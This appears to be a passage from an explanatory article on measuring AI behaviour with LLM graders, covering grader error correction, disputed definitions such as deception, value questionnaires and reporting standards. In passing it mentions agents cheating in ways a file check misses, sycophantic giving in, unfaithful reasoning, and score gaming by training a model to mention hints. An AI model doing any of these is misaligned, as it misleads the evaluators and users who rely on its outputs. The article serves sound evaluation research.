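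When the behaviour is rare, a small error in the estimate of how often the grader flags harmless answers can change the corrected rate a lot. The grader really flags 10% of harmless answers, which gives the first model a corrected rate of 2%. If the developer thinks it flags 9%, the corrected rate becomes 3.2%, and if they think it flags 11%, it becomes 0.8%.

Measuring *h* and *f* requires a reference standard for which answers break the rule. Suppose one panel of experts finds 20 violations in 1,000 answers and a stricter panel finds 60. The grader's error rates depend on which panel is used as the standard, and the corrected violation rate is 2% with the first panel and 6% with the second. The correction removes the grader's errors relative to a panel, but it can't establish which panel is right.

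Statistics from unlabelled verdicts are no substitute for checking the verdicts against known answers. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten claims. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew which claims each contained. A standard measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for the grader's verdicts and 0.523 for perfect ones. The measure depended mostly on how much the answers differed, much as an exam's reliability depends on how much the candidates differ.

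Comparing several graders provides more information. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* estimates model quality and grader reliability together, using comparisons without labels. Its rankings agreed with human preferences better than rankings that weighted every grader equally. But if most graders share a mistake, as the safety graders did, a grader that avoids it may look unreliable.

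The direction of a grader's errors matters as much as their number. Zhu's grader marked 10.4% of absent claims as present but only 0.1% of present claims as absent. Suppose one safety grader flags 10.4% of harmless answers and misses 0.1% of violations, while another flags 0.1% of harmless answers and misses 10.4% of violations. Both would be right about 95% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of violations and harmless answers. But if a model breaks the rule in 2% of its answers, the first grader would flag 12.2% of them and the second would flag 1.9%.

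Fiedler shows that correcting one model's results with grader error rates measured on another can reverse a comparison. Suppose the grader flags 10% of the first model's harmless answers but 12% of the second's, perhaps because the second model writes more bluntly. The second model's reported rate rises to 12.8%. Correcting it with the error rates measured on the first model gives 3.5%. The second model then appears to misbehave nearly twice as often as the first, when it actually misbehaves half as often.

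Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, on biology questions from a multiple-choice exam for language models. Mistral Large graded the answers of two models, and its grading quality on the scale from 0 to 1 was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. A correction that divides by 0.09 makes any mismatch in the error rates about eleven times as large. The exam questions have definite answers, so a disputed criterion can't be the main cause.

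Labels are expensive, so it helps to get more out of a few of them. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate and the grader's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that is plausible given the labels. Their method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of simpler methods, and up to about 30% lower when they treated answers separately according to the grader's confidence. The method still needs some labels, but the gains were largest when labels were scarce.

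### Qualities with a disputed definition

Deception is one quality that competent people define differently. Suppose a user asks an AI system whether a product is safe, and the system truthfully describes a test the product passed but leaves out one it failed. One person may call this deceptive because it misleads the user, while another may reserve the word for false statements.

Developers usually handle such cases by collecting several human ratings, treating the majority rating as correct and choosing the grader that matches it most often. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this can pick the wrong grader when an answer has more than one defensible rating, which they call rating indeterminacy. The trouble starts when raters have to choose one option. Suppose ten people rate each of two answers:

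| | Forced to choose one label | Free to mark every defensible label |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A: all ten think it could go either way | 5 "deceptive", 5 "not deceptive" | 10 accept "deceptive", 10 accept "not deceptive" |
| Answer B: five are sure it is deceptive and five are sure it isn't | 5 "deceptive", 5 "not deceptive" | 5 accept "deceptive", 5 accept "not deceptive" |

Answers A and B get identical forced ratings, but all the raters would accept either verdict on A, while half would think either verdict on B was wrong. Raters who are unsure about A should also be easier to sway with an anchor than raters with firm but opposite views of B. Researchers who collect only forced ratings can't tell the two cases apart.

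Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual procedure could select a grader that performed up to 31% worse than the one their approach selected. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, shows how this happens with online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The available data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so nobody knows how many of the people behind it would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues tried different assumptions and calculated how often two graders would make the same decision as people about whether a comment was toxic:

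| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Mistral Small goes from being nearly always wrong to always right, though none of its verdicts change. A grader that called almost every comment toxic would produce this pattern. The comparison depends on what people meant by "hard to say", which more accurate grading can't determine.

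A simple remedy is to let raters mark every label they consider reasonable, or to add a "maybe" option with a clear meaning. In simulations in the earlier version, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a grader as three without it.

Chehbouni and colleagues point out that researchers often validate graders by correlating their scores with human scores, which helps only if the human scores measure the intended quality. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluations of computer-written text, which found that researchers defined the same criteria inconsistently and sometimes not at all. If raters take good character to mean politeness, a grader could match their scores perfectly and still measure politeness instead of character.

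### Questionnaires about a model's values

Some researchers give language models opinion surveys written for people and compare the answers with those from different countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 such questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They listed the answer options in ascending or descending order and asked for either the number of an option or its text. These changes in format often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who used only one format could therefore mistake an effect of that format for a cultural leaning.

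The models were also unstable when the question about values was indirect. Khan and colleagues had them rate job applicants' cover letters written in different cultural tones, such as individualist or collectivist. Asking the models to give their reasons first significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions. So did telling them to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

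Khan and colleagues didn't ask factual questions in the same formats, which weakens what otherwise looks like strong support for the hypothesis where no right answer exists. Some of the changes may also be relevant to the judgment. A hiring manager and a career coach could reasonably look for different things in a letter, and a model that works through its reasons may give a more considered answer.

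Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives in some countries more than in others, based on questions that forced it to choose. Khan and colleagues also found unequal values when they gave GPT-4o four options that all expressed a preference. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of the 11 countries.

The two results don't contradict each other, because the questions differ. Someone who is almost indifferent between tea and coffee might say "no preference" if allowed to, yet pick tea nine times out of ten if forced to choose. The forced choices would reveal a consistent tendency but exaggerate how much it matters to them. GPT-4o might have such weak tendencies, or its training might have taught it to pick the neutral option on sensitive subjects. To find out, researchers would have to test whether either set of answers predicts what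 the model does in a task that affects the lives of people in different countries, such as planning how to distribute lifesaving medicine.

### The case against trusting only crisp evaluations

A clearly defined target removes one source of error, but it can leave out the behaviour that matters. If developers select by the file comparison alone, they may favour agents that cheat in ways it doesn't cover.

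Conversely, a loosely defined quality can produce a trustworthy comparison if everyone follows the same procedure. Take the faithfulness of written reasoning, which is whether the steps a model writes down reflect how it reached its answer. People disagree about what would count as faithful. But a researcher can add a hint to a set of questions, keep 100 cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint. Suppose the results for two models are as follows:

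| | Clear mention | Borderline | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Second model | 20 | 10 | 70 |

The first model scores between 70% and 80% and the second between 20% and 30%, depending on how the grader treats borderline cases. The first model therefore scores higher under any reading of "mention". Even if the grader also got 10% of verdicts wrong, a true gap of 50 points would shrink only to 40. With the same grader, the difference between 1% and 2% of answers breaking a clear rule was barely detectable. The size of a difference relative to plausible grading errors is therefore a better guide to whether to trust it than how precise the definition is.

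That holds only if the grader makes similar errors on both models. If the second model apologises more often and the grader reacts to apologies, a large gap could come from style. The comparison also covers only what the procedure measures, so a developer could raise a model's score by training it to mention hints, without making the rest of its reasoning any more faithful.

Sycophancy raises a similar problem. A common-sense test is to disagree with a model's answer and see whether it gives in. A large difference between two models would be informative, but giving in isn't always flattery. If a doctor disputes a model's claim about a drug, the objection is evidence, and a sensible adviser would reconsider. False objections to simple sums would make the results less ambiguous, but the test would no longer show how the model responds when users might be right.

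### What an evaluation report should disclose

To repeat the grading, a reader needs to know the exact rule and prompt, the response scale, the grader's version and settings, and whether the grader saw a reference answer. If the evaluation allowed several attempts per request, the report should give the number of attempts and the rate for a single attempt.

The report should then include how often verdicts changed when the grader saw the same answer again, and when the layout, wording or order changed. It should give a chance-corrected figure alongside raw agreement, because violations are often rare. For questionnaires, the results under each format matter more than their average, and at least one format should include a neutral option. Khan and colleagues also recommend registering the design in advance, so that researchers can't pick the format with the most striking result.

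Evaluators should report missed violations and false alarms separately for each model, using a labelled sample that includes answers the grader passed as well as answers it flagged. Without the passed answers, they can't estimate how many violations the grader missed. Zhu also recommends breaking the errors down by rubric line. In Zhu's experiment, 5 of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might have removed many of the errors. Where the definition of a violation is open to dispute, evaluators should also report who labelled the answers, what instructions the labellers had, and how often they considered more than one label defensible.

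Finally, the report should give both the raw and the corrected rate, with a confidence interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the interval must account for uncertainty in both the graded answers and the smaller labelled set. Suppose a grader flags 11.6% of 10,000 answers. To measure its error rates, people label another 500 harmless answers and 100 violations, and the grader flags 50 of the harmless answers and 90 of the violations. The corrected rate is then 2%, with an interval from 0% to about 5%. Grading ten times as many answers would hardly narrow the interval, but labelling ten times as many harmless ones would cut the margin of error from about 3.3 percentage points to 1.3.
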